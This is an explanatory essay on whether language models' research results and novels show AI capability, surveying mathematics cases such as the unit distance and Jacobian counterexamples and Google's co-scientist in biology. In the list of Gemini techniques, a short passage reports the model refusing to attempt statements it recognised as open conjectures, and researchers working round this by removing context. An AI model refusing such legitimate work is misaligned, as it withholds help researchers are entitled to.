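# Research results and long fiction by language models as evidence about AI capability and timelines

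## Why research results and novels are used to judge language models

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue any text it is given. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. Researchers, forecasters and critics disagree about how close these models are to matching people at most intellectual work, and they often discuss two kinds of achievement: new results in science and mathematics, and book-length stories.

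Cole Wyeth, who studies the mathematical theory of AI, judged language models by both their research and their writing in a February 2025 post on the forum LessWrong. Wyeth wrote that they had "never done anything important". In Wyeth's view, they had proved no theorem that anyone cared about and written nothing that anyone would want to read in ten years, or even in one. Although they seemed to have memorised more than any human could, they had produced no new connection or insight in any area of science. Wyeth called this a crux, meaning that the larger disagreement depended on it.

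Abram Demski, a researcher in AI safety, quoted the passage and asked the same forum whether anyone could name an insight from a language model that had helped a scientific or mathematical project and was available nowhere else, so that the model could not have copied it from its training data. Demski had heard of one possible example second-hand. A chemist stuck on one step of a synthesis had searched the internet without luck, then asked a language model, which gave a plausible explanation of the problem and suggested a change to the setup that worked. The chemist kept searching, now using these details, and still found no trace of the idea. Demski also cited an experiment as a reason to expect such cases. Researchers trained a model further on only the distances between an unnamed city and other cities, and the model could then identify the unnamed city as Paris. Demski granted that the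 experiment was artificial, since people already knew the answer.

Wyeth's sentence about theorems is no longer true, and Wyeth has since revised the accompanying forecasts. In *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR names three problems from well-known lists that were solved with the help of AI in 2026. One is the Jacobian conjecture, which the mathematician Stephen Smale included in his 1998 list of problems for the next century.

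Much depends on what "important" means. In *AI can obviously create new knowledge*, the blogger Andy Masley (2025) defines knowledge as justified true belief and concludes that a model can easily give someone such a belief that nobody has held before. The product of two arbitrary fifty-digit numbers would qualify, though nobody would call it a discovery. When others in Demski's thread asked what would count as important, Wyeth answered that a proof of any open conjecture in mathematics would, provided that nobody had made up the conjecture for the purpose, but that spotting errors in private computer code would not. An open problem here is a question that specialists have stated publicly but not yet answered.

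### How a language model writes

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which may be short words, pieces of longer words or punctuation marks. The model is a neural network, made of layers of simple calculating nodes with connections of varying strength. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that training sets these strengths, called weights, using an algorithm that adjusts them to improve the network's performance when it makes a mistake on an example. A language model's basic task is to predict the next token. After enough training, it can take any passage and give a probability for every token that might follow.

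To produce text, software picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the passage and runs the network again on the longer passage. A page of prose takes several hundred rounds, and a novel takes well over a hundred thousand. In each round, the network's output depends only on its weights and the text so far.

The context window is the largest amount of text, counted in tokens, that the model can take into account at once. This includes the user's instructions, any documents the user supplies and whatever the model has written so far. A novel of 100,000 words is roughly 130,000 tokens. The first version of ChatGPT could hold only a few thousand, so the opening of a long story no longer fit in the window after a chapter or two. Leading models can now take in a whole novel, though they may not make good use of every passage. Developers have also trained models to write out long intermediate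 working before they answer, and according to the safety report, these "reasoning systems" have brought particular gains in mathematics, coding and science.

Most of the research results and long stories in this debate came from a model with a scaffold, which is software that gives the model memory, tools, plans or other copies of itself to work with. A scaffold for fiction might keep an outline and a list of characters and put the relevant parts into the context window before the model writes each chapter. One for mathematics might send a draft proof to a checking program and return the errors to the model. Building a scaffold is part of elicitation, which means getting a model to show an ability through prompts, examples, tools, repeated attempts or further training.

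Capability here means what a model can do with the best available prompting, tools and computing budget, as opposed to what it did on one occasion. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defined the word more loosely, as the range of tasks a system can perform and how competently it performs them, but warned that success on a test depends heavily on which examples the testers choose. Under the stricter definition, a genuine success shows that the model can do at least that much, but a failure is weaker evidence, because the model may lack the ability or its users may have prompted it badly, allowed too little computing time or given up after one try.

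### What the two tests have in common

People have usually judged language models by giving them exams. According to RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years Whether Large Language Models Can Make New Scientific Discoveries* (2025), a rising score may show only that the model was trained on the questions. AI art may be new, but a doubter can always deny that it shows real creativity. The commentary placed scientific discovery between exams and art, because a novel prediction cannot come directly from the training data and a laboratory can confirm it.

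An open problem offers most of the same protection, because the model can't have seen a published answer unless one lies forgotten in an old paper under another name. Mathematicians have tried to rule out that possibility. The First Proof challenge of February 2026, which Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes, gave entrants one week to have their models solve ten research-level questions, and its organisers later tested four systems on a second batch of ten previously unseen problems. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) suggests a more radical control, training a model only on mathematics up to a certain date and comparing its discoveries with those that people later made.

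Research and long fiction also both require many steps that depend on one another. In July 2025, after AI systems had done very well on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the mathematician Daniel Litt urged caution in a comment that Simon Willison (2025) reproduced. Litt observed that Olympiad contestants spend an average of an hour and a half on each problem, while good research takes months or years. Litt listed long context, long-term planning and consistency among the likely obstacles. Models have since advanced well beyond Olympiad problems, but the list still explains why people regard research as a different kind of test from a contest.

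The same list could apply to a novel. A character who dies in chapter four must not be alive in chapter thirty, and a secret that drives the plot has to stay secret until someone discovers it. A story has long-range coherence when its facts, characters, chronology and causes stay consistent across its whole length. Few other tasks show so clearly whether a system can keep track of its own earlier decisions, and any reader can notice when it fails. Partly for that reason, surveys of AI researchers have long included the question of when a machine will write a bestselling novel. However, a mistake such as a muddled date does not ruin a novel, while a single false step can make a proof worthless.

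### Checking a proof and judging a novel

Verification cost, the time and money needed to find out whether an output is right or good, varies enormously between tasks. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026) lists low-cost checks that a computer can do: running a candidate program, repeating a numerical calculation, or passing a formal proof through a kernel, a small program that checks each inference against fixed rules. Experts still have to judge whether a result is new, how much it explains, and how far a physical approximation holds.

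Even a machine-checked proof therefore establishes only a formal result under stated assumptions, according to *From Solvers to Research* (2026). Someone must still determine whether the formal statement captures the intended mathematics, whether the result is new and important, and how much of the work humans did. According to RAND's commentary, correct results are easy to produce by chaining known facts together, but their interest and importance depend partly on taste and fashion among researchers. A famous open problem avoids some of these difficulties because specialists declared their interest in it before any model tried it.

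For similar reasons, Wyeth preferred mathematics to laboratory science as a test. A reader can verify an original idea in mathematics without running an experiment. In biology or chemistry, an outsider cannot easily tell whether a proposal is significant, or whether the model proposed hundreds of ideas and most failed.

No program can check a novel the way a proof assistant's kernel checks a proof. A person reading at an ordinary pace needs six or seven hours to read 100,000 words, and two readers may then disagree about the book. Wyeth's own measure, whether anyone would still want to read the novel a year later, takes a year to apply. Researchers can count some features, such as contradictions in the plot, but a story without any may still be dull.

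The difference affects what models achieve as well as how people grade them. Google DeepMind's FunSearch used a language model to write millions of programs and an automatic evaluator to score them. A few of those programs produced a cap set (a collection of points in a certain kind of grid with no three in a line) of 512 points in eight dimensions, a result that mathematicians already had some interest in. The share of attempts that succeeded hardly mattered, because discarding a failed program took almost no effort. But if one draft novel in a thousand were excellent, somebody would have to read for about 6,000 hours to find it.

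### Once, reliably, and without help

The statement "AI can now do research" may mean that a model has done it once, does it reliably, or does it without human help. Evidence for one of these claims does not necessarily support the others.

Demski's question concerned the weakest of them. If the story about the chemist is true, the claim that language models never have insights is false. The story doesn't show how many other chemists asked a model for help and got nothing useful.

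Measuring reliability requires a record of failures as well as successes. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) measures what it calls outcome consistency by giving a system the same task repeatedly and recording whether it succeeds each time. The tasks a model completes occasionally can be much longer than those it completes dependably. A common measure is the time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time, based on how long a skilled person needs. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecast a time horizon of years to decades by the end of 2026 on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. For success nine times out of ten, the forecast was closer to hours or days.

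Human help is the hardest thing for outsiders to see. METR collected announcements in which the prompt seemed to contain no expertise. In Anthropic's account of its work on the Riemann hypothesis, for instance, a staff member who was not a mathematician told Claude to "take a real stab" at the problem and left the mathematical choices to the model. METR cautions that expertise may still have gone into choosing the problem, training the model and verifying the solution. *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a practical guide, ranks ways of working by how much autonomy the AI has. Even at the highest level, a person supplies the idea and a plan, guides the work, checks the result, confirms that it is original and decides whether it is worth publishing. A model that chose its own questions because it found them interesting would be autonomous in a much stronger sense.

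Observers disagree about how to divide credit between humans and models. One participant in Demski's thread argued for crediting both, citing a mathematics paper by Ghrist, Gould and Lopez. Language models had proposed an interesting conjecture for the paper and found a more elegant proof than the human one, while the human authors discarded many wrong proofs. If observers credit every such insight to the humans until a model can do the entire job, the last step will look like a sudden leap even though most of the ability had existed for some time. Wyeth replied that the humans had proved the results first and that the results may not have been new, though the example did shift Wyeth's view slightly. The argument for shared credit seems right as a guide to trends. But the human share may still have been large, and forecasts about replacing researchers depend on its size.

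### What makes an event an indicator

Timelines are estimates of when AI will reach a stated level, such as doing all the work of a human researcher. The level has to be stated because popular terms like "artificial general intelligence" have no standard definition, as *If you're forecasting AI progress or asking someone about their timelines* points out. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* defines the term as AI that can cost-effectively replace humans in more than 95 percent of economic activity, including jobs that do not exist yet.

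A theorem or a novel falls far short of that, but it can still serve as an indicator, though only if it is more likely to appear when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. A chess computer's victory over the world champion in 1997 was weak evidence about general intelligence, because fast search through chess positions could produce it without any general ability.

The absence of an event can also be evidence, and Wyeth argued this way in February 2025. Two months later the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel did the same in a remark METR quotes, saying that models had memorized nearly every known fact but, as far as he knew, had not made a single discovery. If general reasoning ability combined with vast knowledge would have produced discoveries by then, their absence was evidence against that ability. The strength of this evidence depends on how good a chance the models had had to make discoveries.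 METR suggests that a change in training may explain what happened next, as developers moved from having models imitate human text to training them directly on tasks with real outcomes. If so, the lack of discoveries by early 2025 was informative about the models of that time but much less so about their successors.

*What Indicators Should We Watch* sets out the slowest and fastest courses of AI progress that its author could defend, then looks for observable differences between them. In the slow scenario, models keep improving at self-contained tasks with clear right answers, but problems that take people more than a few hours stay especially difficult. In the fast scenario, the training methods that worked for mathematics and programming also work where answers are not clearly right or wrong, and systems can follow a plan for hours and eventually for months. Better scores on short mathematics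 problems fit both scenarios, so they do little to distinguish them, but a proof that would have taken specialists months fits the fast scenario better.

A good novel planned and written by a model would be evidence for the fast scenario both because it is long and because it has no answer key. It would also be harder to recognise than a research result. Julius Simonelli, who read the essay in draft, asked how anyone could know that newer models had not improved at tasks without black-and-white answers, since performance on such tasks is by definition difficult to measure. The example discussed was poetry.

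## Cases in mathematics and theoretical computer science

Mathematicians have documented their work with language models unusually well, often publishing the prompts and sometimes the whole conversation. How much a case can show about a model depends on who chose the problem, what people told the model, who had the decisive idea and how people checked the result. FunSearch, which produced its cap set in 2023, comes from an earlier stage, when people had to supply a program that scored every candidate answer.

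### Two studies from 2025

In October 2025, Adil Salim needed a small lemma for a project on optimal transport, the study of the most efficient way to move one distribution of mass onto another. *Accelerating mathematical research with language models* (Salim, 2025) includes the conversation with GPT-5-Pro that led to a proof, and marks in blue the parts whose ideas came mostly from the model.

The lemma concerns a convex function, whose graph is shaped like a bowl. Adding a small multiple *t* of a bumpy function *h* may put dents in the bowl. The biconjugate is the highest convex function that fits underneath the dented one. Salim wanted to show that, at almost every point, the slope of the biconjugate differs from the slope of the original function by *t* times the slope of *h*, as it would if the sum had stayed convex.

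When Salim asked for a direct proof, the model mostly gave wrong ones. It assumed that the bowl was firmly curved throughout a small neighbourhood, while Salim had assumed this only at a single point. After Salim pointed out the mistake, the model proposed the conjecture on which the final proof depends: for small enough *t*, the dented bowl and its repaired version agree exactly at that point, though not necessarily at nearby points. Salim suggested proving this by showing that the dented bowl never dips below its tangent at the point. The model proved this inside a small ball. It correctly proposed extending the argument outside the ball but repeatedly reversed an inequality, so Salim finished that step alone. The model wrote the last step, from heights to slopes, correctly on its first attempt.

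Salim checked the proof, and Wilfrid Gangbo, whose earlier lemma had inspired this one, reviewed its main proposition. Salim did not claim to be certain that the result was new. He and the model share credit for the decisive idea, since the model found the right statement and Salim found how to prove it.

Three weeks later, Bubeck, Coester and colleagues (2025) reported four new results in mathematics in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* and called them modest in scope. Seven of the fourteen authors worked at OpenAI.

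One result answers Problem 848 on a public list of questions by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. The problem concerns sets of whole numbers, up to some large limit, in which multiplying any two members, or a member by itself, and adding 1 always gives a multiple of the square of a prime. The numbers that leave remainder 7 when divided by 25 form such a set, because 7 × 7 + 1 = 50 is a multiple of 25, and they make up 4 percent of all whole numbers. Erdős asked whether any other such set could be larger. Wouter van Doorn had already posted a simple argument that no such set could contain more than about 10.5 percent of the numbers up to the limit.

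Mehtaab Sawhney of Columbia University gave GPT-5 Pro a prompt based on another visitor's comment on the same website suggesting where that argument was wasteful. The reply contained the new idea that a single member outside the expected pattern severely restricts all the others. This cuts the cap to about 5.5 percent, or to about 3.8 percent if the unexpected member is even. Since 3.8 is less than 4, a set of the largest size can't contain an unexpected even member. The model made many errors when it tried to go further, and Sawhney and Mark Sellke of OpenAI turned the idea into a complete proof. They described the model's step as "sandwiched between two layers of human mathematics".

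Christian Coester of Oxford works on a problem in which a player must step into each of a series of regions without knowing where the next will be, and tries to travel as little as possible. When each region lies inside the last, one natural rule is to always move to the point in the new region nearest the start. Coester asked GPT-5 to prove or disprove that a player following this rule never travels more than π/2. After 16 minutes it returned a sequence of regions that makes the distance grow without limit, although a player who knew the sequence in advance would travel at most 1. One step had a false justification, which Coester easily replaced. Coester also wanted a limit on how well any rule can do in *d* dimensions. Coester devised the geometric construction for that result, and the model suggested splitting the space into planes and repeating the construction in each, which raised the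 known limit from √*d* to about 1.11√*d*.

The other two results came from GPT-5 in a scaffold for mathematical research, with almost no human mathematics in the prompts. The first is an inequality between the numbers of different five-point shapes in a tree, which is a network without loops. Bubeck and Nati Linial had posed it in a 2013 preprint. The researchers asked GPT-5 to prove a known, related inequality, then put that proof in the context window and asked it to prove the open case. They also rejected a few incorrect proofs.

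The second answers a question from a 2012 conference on learning theory. A network grows as new points attach to existing ones at random, with a bias that depends on a hidden number *w*. The question is whether an observer can work out *w* from a single late snapshot of the network. The model's approach was to count the leaves, the points with only one connection. Their share approaches 3(*w* + 1)² / (2(*w* + 2)(2*w* + 1)), which rises steadily from two thirds toward three quarters as *w* grows from 1, so the observer can work out *w* from the share. The authors filled in some details missing from the model's argument.

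By 2025, a model could already produce the decisive idea with little or no help, but these were questions that few people had tried. The main earlier paper on the tree inequality had three citations in ten years. The same scaffold had also failed on several Erdős problems.

### Knuth's cycles and the Gemini case studies

The computer scientist Donald Knuth had been working for several weeks on a puzzle for a future volume of *The Art of Computer Programming* when a friend, Filip Stappers, gave it to Claude Opus 4.6 (Knuth, *Claude's Cycles*, 2026). The puzzle concerns a cube of *m* × *m* × *m* cells that wraps around at its edges, so that a traveller who leaves on the right reappears on the left. From each cell, one-way streets lead to the next cell in each of three directions. The task is to divide all the streets into three round trips, each of which visits every cell once. Knuth had solved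 the case *m* = 3, and Stappers had found solutions by computer for every *m* from 4 to 16, so a general rule probably existed.

Stappers gave the model Knuth's exact wording, with no mathematical hint, and told it to write up each experiment in a file before starting the next. The model first tried simple formulas and exhaustive search, but neither worked. In its fifteenth experiment it sorted the cells into layers so that every street leads from one layer to the next. A randomised search then found solutions for small cubes, but after experiment 25 the model wrote that such searches could not give a general construction. It went back to one of the solutions, found that the choice of street in each layer depended on only one coordinate, and turned the pattern into a short program in experiment 31, about an hour after the start.

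Stappers ran the program for every odd *m* from 3 to 101, and it worked each time. Knuth then proved that the program's rule works for all odd *m* and is one of exactly 760 rules of the same kind. For even *m*, the model found only isolated solutions. When Stappers asked it to continue, the model eventually could no longer run its own programs correctly. Even the successful session had needed several restarts and repeated reminders to keep notes.

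Woodruff, Cohen-Addad and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini*, collected a much larger set of cases, mostly from theoretical computer science and mostly with an internal version of Google's Gemini Deep Think. They also listed the techniques that had worked:

- **Iteration.** Ask the model to digest a paper, break the problem into small claims that someone can check, and point out each error specifically.
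- **Borrowing from other fields.** Ask for similar problems elsewhere, or for little-known theorems that might fill a gap.
- **Counterexamples first.** Have the model attack a conjecture and test small cases by computer before anyone tries to prove it.
- **Outside theorems.** Have the model name every theorem that a proof relies on, look up the exact statements, and feed them back.
- **Checks on rigour.** Ask the model to expand a sketch into a full proof and confirm that each theorem's conditions hold.
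- **Automatic feedback.** Connect the model to software that runs its code and returns the error messages.
- **Removing the context.** The model sometimes recognised a statement as an open conjecture and refused to attempt it. Giving it only the definitions and the statement usually solved this.

In one case, researchers gave the model a 2015 paper on handing out items that arrive in random order, where each item goes to the person who gains most from it, and asked it to find an open question in the paper and solve it. The model picked a conjecture that a second copy of an item, arriving at the end, adds on average no more value than the item itself would add if it came last. It disproved the conjecture with an example of three items and two people, in which the copies add a total of about 20.43 and the originals 20.3. The researchers checked the arithmetic, which covers only six orders of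 arrival.

In another case, the researchers used the model to review a cryptography preprint that claimed a long-sought method for very short proofs that a computation is correct. They had the model write a review, then criticise and revise its own findings twice. The model found that the paper's definition required two summaries to match for every random choice, while the construction made them match only with high probability. Two outside cryptographers, Aayush Jain and Zhengzhong Jin, confirmed that this flaw was fatal, though they also found less relevant complaints in the review.

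Woodruff and colleagues wrote that a model rarely solves a deep open problem in one attempt. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had solved such a problem in one attempt.

### The unit distance conjecture

Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Points spaced evenly along a line give *n* − 1 such pairs, and a square grid gives about 2*n*. Erdős improved on this by treating a longer distance on the grid as the unit. The squared distance between two grid points is a sum of two squares, and some numbers are sums of two squares in several ways. For example, 65 is both 1 + 64 and 16 + 49, so a point inside a large grid has sixteen neighbours at distance √65. A well-chosen distance gives *n*^(1 + *C*/log log *n*) pairs for some constant *C*. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, and Erdős conjectured that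 no arrangement could keep it above a fixed positive amount.

OpenAI (2026) announced on 20 May that an internal model had disproved this. For infinitely many values of *n*, some arrangement has at least *n*^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number.

The construction generalises the grid. Mathematicians can write grid points as *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1. In this number system, some primes split into two factors that are mirror images, such as 5 = (2 + *i*)(2 − *i*). Choosing different factors from these pairs gives different steps of the same length. Erdős used more and more primes within this system. The model's construction instead uses a fixed set of primes in an infinite sequence of larger number systems, where each prime splits into more and more mirror pairs. The number of steps of the same length then grows exponentially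 with the size of the system.

Larger number systems usually bring complications that cancel the gain. A theorem by Golod and Shafarevich from the 1960s guarantees a series of systems in which the complications stay mild. For a system of size *f*, the arrangement has at most *A*^*f* points and at least *B*^*f*/2 unit distances, where *A* and *B* are constants and *B* is larger than *A*. The exponent therefore stays above 1, close to log *B* / log *A*. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) worked out an example in which the exponent exceeds 1 by only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. Will Sawin, one of the colleagues, refined the argument and raised the excess to 0.014.

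OpenAI had tested the model, a general-purpose one with no scaffold for searching through proofs, on a collection of Erdős problems. According to Alon and colleagues, it produced the mathematics in one shot, and people then improved the presentation with Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The number theorist Arul Shankar read the model's working and found that the model spent most of its effort looking for a counterexample, although most experts believed the conjecture. It tried many ideas quickly, then worked methodically once it reached the crucial one.

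The *Remarks*, by nine mathematicians, confirms the proof, shortens it to a few pages and adds individual comments. Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős problems website, explained that people had missed the construction because finding it required someone to spend serious time on the problem, doubt Erdős's own belief, expect other number systems to help, and know a specialised part of number theory. Sawin identified a further obstacle. In any single number system, the method gives the same bound as Erdős's grid, so results in one system give no hint that larger systems would do better. Jacob Tsimerman had tried to build a counterexample and had thought of letting the systems grow, but found that approach daunting.

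They disagreed about how much the result shows. Melanie Matchett Wood believes that the same experts would have found a counterexample in a similar time if someone had brought them together to look for one. Nobody had a reason to before the model's proof. Wood also pointed out that the result does not show how often AI has wrongly claimed a proof.

Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist, proposed measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest list of hints that would let experts reconstruct it. For this proof, the list might begin with "look for a counterexample", followed by number systems of increasing size to try. Gowers guessed that the full list would be fairly short, and much shorter than the one for Larry Guth and Nets Katz's 2010 proof on a related question. He would still have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, without hesitation. Sébastien Bubeck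 of OpenAI told Scientific American, in *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, that the model had not invented anything fundamentally new.

A later experiment suggests that another company's model could also have found the idea. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a scaffold that coordinates many copies of a model, called agents, as they carry out tasks. Its developers ran it on the unit distance problem using Gemini 3.1 Pro, without internet access. After 15 rounds, it had produced a 22-page draft with the same central approach. However, the developers already knew the answer, and a prompt that even slightly favoured a counterexample would have given away Gowers's first hint.

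### The Jacobian conjecture

A polynomial map turns one list of numbers into another of the same length, using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. At each point, its Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches or shrinks volume nearby. Wherever the determinant is not zero, the map can be reversed close to that point. In 1939 Ott-Heinrich Keller conjectured that if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map can reverse the entire map.

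On 19 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, announced on X a counterexample to an 87-year-old mathematical conjecture. He had used Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. The formula fit in 216 characters, according to a news story that Human Progress reposted as *AI helps disprove 87 year old mathematical conjecture*.

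Terence Tao explained the example in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). The map has three variables and its Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but it sends the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0), so it has no inverse. Checking this takes only school algebra. For example, the last of the map's three formulas is 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*, which at the second point gives 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0.

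Such a map is hard to find. Its formulas have degree seven, so the determinant could contain 1,329 nonconstant terms, all of which must cancel. Three general polynomials of degree seven in three variables have only 360 coefficients to adjust, 120 each. Tao concluded that a brute-force search would be very unlikely to succeed.

In announcing a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, Alpöge credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude Fable with work that led to the map, according to *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026). Ramos and colleagues checked the example in the proof assistant Isabelle, and others published a check in Lean, another proof assistant, on the same day. Alpöge is a research mathematician, so some of the expertise may have come from the prompts. The counterexample settles the conjecture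 in every dimension above two, but the two-dimensional case remains open (Monash Lens, *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*).

### Anthropic's result on the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns the zeta function, whose zeros control how far the prime numbers stray from their average spacing. It states that all the zeros except a known, regular series lie on one line. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute named it one of seven Millennium Prize problems and offered a million dollars for each.

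In *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026), METR quoted the prompt behind "Anthropic's Riemann result" but did not state what Claude had established. METR listed the Poincaré conjecture as the only Millennium problem solved at the time, so it did not count the result as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The quoted prompt is evidence only of how little direction a person gave the model.

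### Human and model contributions compared

A dash marks a point that remains unclear.

| Case | Origin or choice of problem | What people told the model | Decisive idea | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convex analysis lemma, October 2025 | Salim's research | The goal, corrections and a method | Shared | Salim, with a review by Gangbo |
| Erdős Problem 848, November 2025 | Public list | A hint from a website comment | Model | Human authors, who completed the proof |
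| Chasing regions, November 2025 | Coester's research | A yes-or-no question; later, a construction | Model for one rule, shared for the general limit | Coester, who corrected errors |
| Tree inequality and network question, November 2025 | Published open problems | The question, plus a related proof for the tree | Model | Human authors |
| Knuth's cycles, February 2026 | Knuth | The problem and an order to keep notes | Model | Computer tests, then Knuth's proof |
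| Item-sharing conjecture, early 2026 | Model, from a paper it received | To find and solve an open question | Model | Researchers |
| Unit distance, May 2026 | OpenAI, from Erdős's problems | The problem | Model, using known theory | OpenAI staff and outside mathematicians |
| Jacobian, July 2026 | Akhil Mathew raised it | — | Claude Fable, by Alpöge's account | Lean and Isabelle |

The importance of the problems rose fastest. In November 2025 a model could settle a question that only a handful of people had studied. Six months later one solved the unit distance problem, for which Erdős had offered $500, and in July 2026 Alpöge used another to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939. Both answers were counterexamples, which a machine might find by trying many things and getting lucky. Gowers at first misheard the unit distance news as a proof of the conjecture, which would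 have needed a major new idea, and was relieved to learn that it was a counterexample. However, Tao's count of the cancellations makes luck an unlikely explanation for the Jacobian counterexample.

The human share of the work shrank less evenly. Salim and Sawhney had to supply hints and repair errors, while the model in the unit distance case needed only the problem. Yet two months later a specialist worked with Claude Fable on the Jacobian conjecture, and it is unclear how much of the work the specialist did. Most claims that a model worked alone come from the company that built it, which also decides which runs to publish. People still do much of the work that follows a proof. For example, Sawin simplified the unit distance argument so that it needs one prime instead of the many the model had used.

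The method of checking changed the most. In 2025 the authors read the proofs themselves, and experts did the same for the unit distance result. Victor Wang, one of the nine, noted that fewer people might have been willing to check a longer argument. Length matters much less when a computer does the checking, as it did for the Jacobian counterexample, which was checked in Lean and Isabelle within about a day of the announcement. However, proof assistants do not check attribution. Wood complained that the model's unit distance paper failed to cite closely related earlier work that was probably in the model's training data.

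## Cases in laboratory and observational science

Laboratory experiments are slow, so some researchers have tested language models by asking about their own unpublished discoveries. Others have tested a model's new suggestions in the laboratory.

### Google's co-scientist and the stolen tails

In 2025 Google announced its AI co-scientist, a system that gives several copies of the language model Gemini different roles. One copy drafts hypotheses from the scientific literature, another criticises them, and others rank them in a tournament and try to improve the highest-ranked ones.

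Tiago Costa of Imperial College London first asked Google's AI co-scientist how bacteria begin conjugation, the direct transfer of DNA from one cell to another. It returned five hypotheses, and Costa realised that testing even the best of them would take many months. His colleague José Penadés then suggested asking a question that their laboratories had already answered, as the two recall in *What did Google's AI Co-Scientist "Discover"?*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution.

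Penadés and Costa wanted to know how certain stretches of bacterial DNA, called cf-PICIs, spread so widely. They can carry genes for antibiotic resistance, and they occur in more than 200 species of bacteria, according to O'Hare, in *‘Microbial piracy’ uncovers new way to fight drug-resistant infections*. Cf-PICIs can build their own heads like those of phages, the viruses that infect bacteria, but they can't build tails. A phage's head holds its DNA, and its tail attaches to a bacterium and injects the DNA. The tail determines which bacteria the phage can infect, usually a single species or strain.

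For years, Penadés had assumed that infected bacteria release only complete particles, with head and tail. It was therefore puzzling that a cf-PICI would copy itself and pack its DNA into heads, yet hardly any of that DNA reached other bacteria. Then a student deleted the dormant phages in a bacterium one at a time. After one deletion the transfer stopped, though the cf-PICI stayed active. Perhaps one phage activated the cf-PICI and a different one supplied the tails. *Chimeric infective particles expand species boundaries in phage-inducible chromosomal island mobilization*, by He, Patkowski and colleagues, reports the team's eventual answer, which is that the heads leave the cell without tails and pick up loose ones outside, from phages of various species.

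The co-scientist received the research question, the introduction to the team's paper and its list of references, according to Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025). Two days later it had five ranked hypotheses. The first was that cf-PICI heads attach to the tails of many different phages. The system recommended looking at two proteins that join head to tail. The team had already found that these proteins control which tails fit. The system also suggested that cf-PICIs might spread by conjugation, an idea Penadés had never considered and the team has started to test.

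*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026), written by the system's developers and their collaborators, reports that the top hypothesis "precisely matched the primary discovery". Penadés, a co-author, described the match more narrowly on the podcast, saying that the system had given "the final picture" without explaining how or when heads and tails meet, and that its output lacked many of the new concepts in the team's paper. When the researchers pressed it on the mechanism in a second round, its answer was "crap". Penadés said they had left this out of the preprint.

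A participant in Demski's forum thread objected that the team had already published a related finding and given it to the system. This was most likely *A widespread family of phage-inducible chromosomal islands only steals bacteriophage tails* (2023), whose title contains much of the answer. Its abstract adds that cf-PICIs need only phage tails to make working particles, and any phage biologist knows that the tail determines the host. The remaining step was to conclude that an element found in many species probably uses many kinds of tail.

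Penadés agrees that all the pieces were public and calls the question a lucky choice for both sides. But specialists had had the same pieces for years without putting them together, which Penadés blames on their assumption about complete particles. Costa adds that the answer could not have leaked, because the team was keeping it secret until it had filed a patent. The best reply to the objection is a comparison in *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* (Gottweis, Penades and colleagues, 2025). The team gave other language models the same input, and according to Penadés none found the answer. So the clues did not make the answer obvious to every model of the time, though this is still a single question.

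Another participant in the thread thought five guesses made the result less impressive, since one of them was likely to resemble an answer the judges already knew. The matching guess came first, which weakens this objection.

In a broader test, experts ranked proposals from four AI systems from 1 (best) to 4 (worst) on 11 research goals that the experts had set, without knowing which system had written which. The co-scientist did best, but its average rank of 2.36 was only slightly better than the 2.5 expected from random ranking.

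Someone who knows the answer can also help a model without meaning to. Alex Lupsasca, a physicist at Vanderbilt University and OpenAI, asked GPT-5 Pro for the symmetries of an equation that describes waves around a rotating black hole. He had recently found them himself, in work the model had not seen. After five minutes, the model replied that the equation had only trivial symmetries. Lupsasca started again with an easier version, without the black hole. The model solved it and then answered the original question correctly in 18 minutes. Bubeck and colleagues present this as a sign that models need a warm-up, but a physicist who didn't know the answer might have believed the first reply.

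### New suggestions in the laboratory

Google's collaborators also tested proposals whose outcome they did not know. The co-scientist searched 2,300 approved drugs for any that might also treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a fast-growing blood cancer. Oncologists chose five of its 30 highest-ranked suggestions, and three of the five inhibited leukaemia cells in the laboratory. All three already had some supporting evidence, and one, binimetinib, had shown only limited benefit in an earlier trial on patients with advanced leukaemia.

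The researchers then asked for candidates with no earlier laboratory evidence against this cancer. Experts picked three, and one of them, KIRA6, worked. It halved the growth of one line of leukaemia cells at a concentration of 10 nanomolar, while a comparison line of cells without leukaemia needed 180. Doctors would want that gap in a drug, but two of the other leukaemia lines needed 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, so a dose high enough to affect them would do more damage to the comparison cells than to the leukaemia cells. The idea was also not entirely new. Other researchers had already tried to attack leukaemia through the protein that KIRA6 blocks, and the system rated its own proposal as moderately novel.

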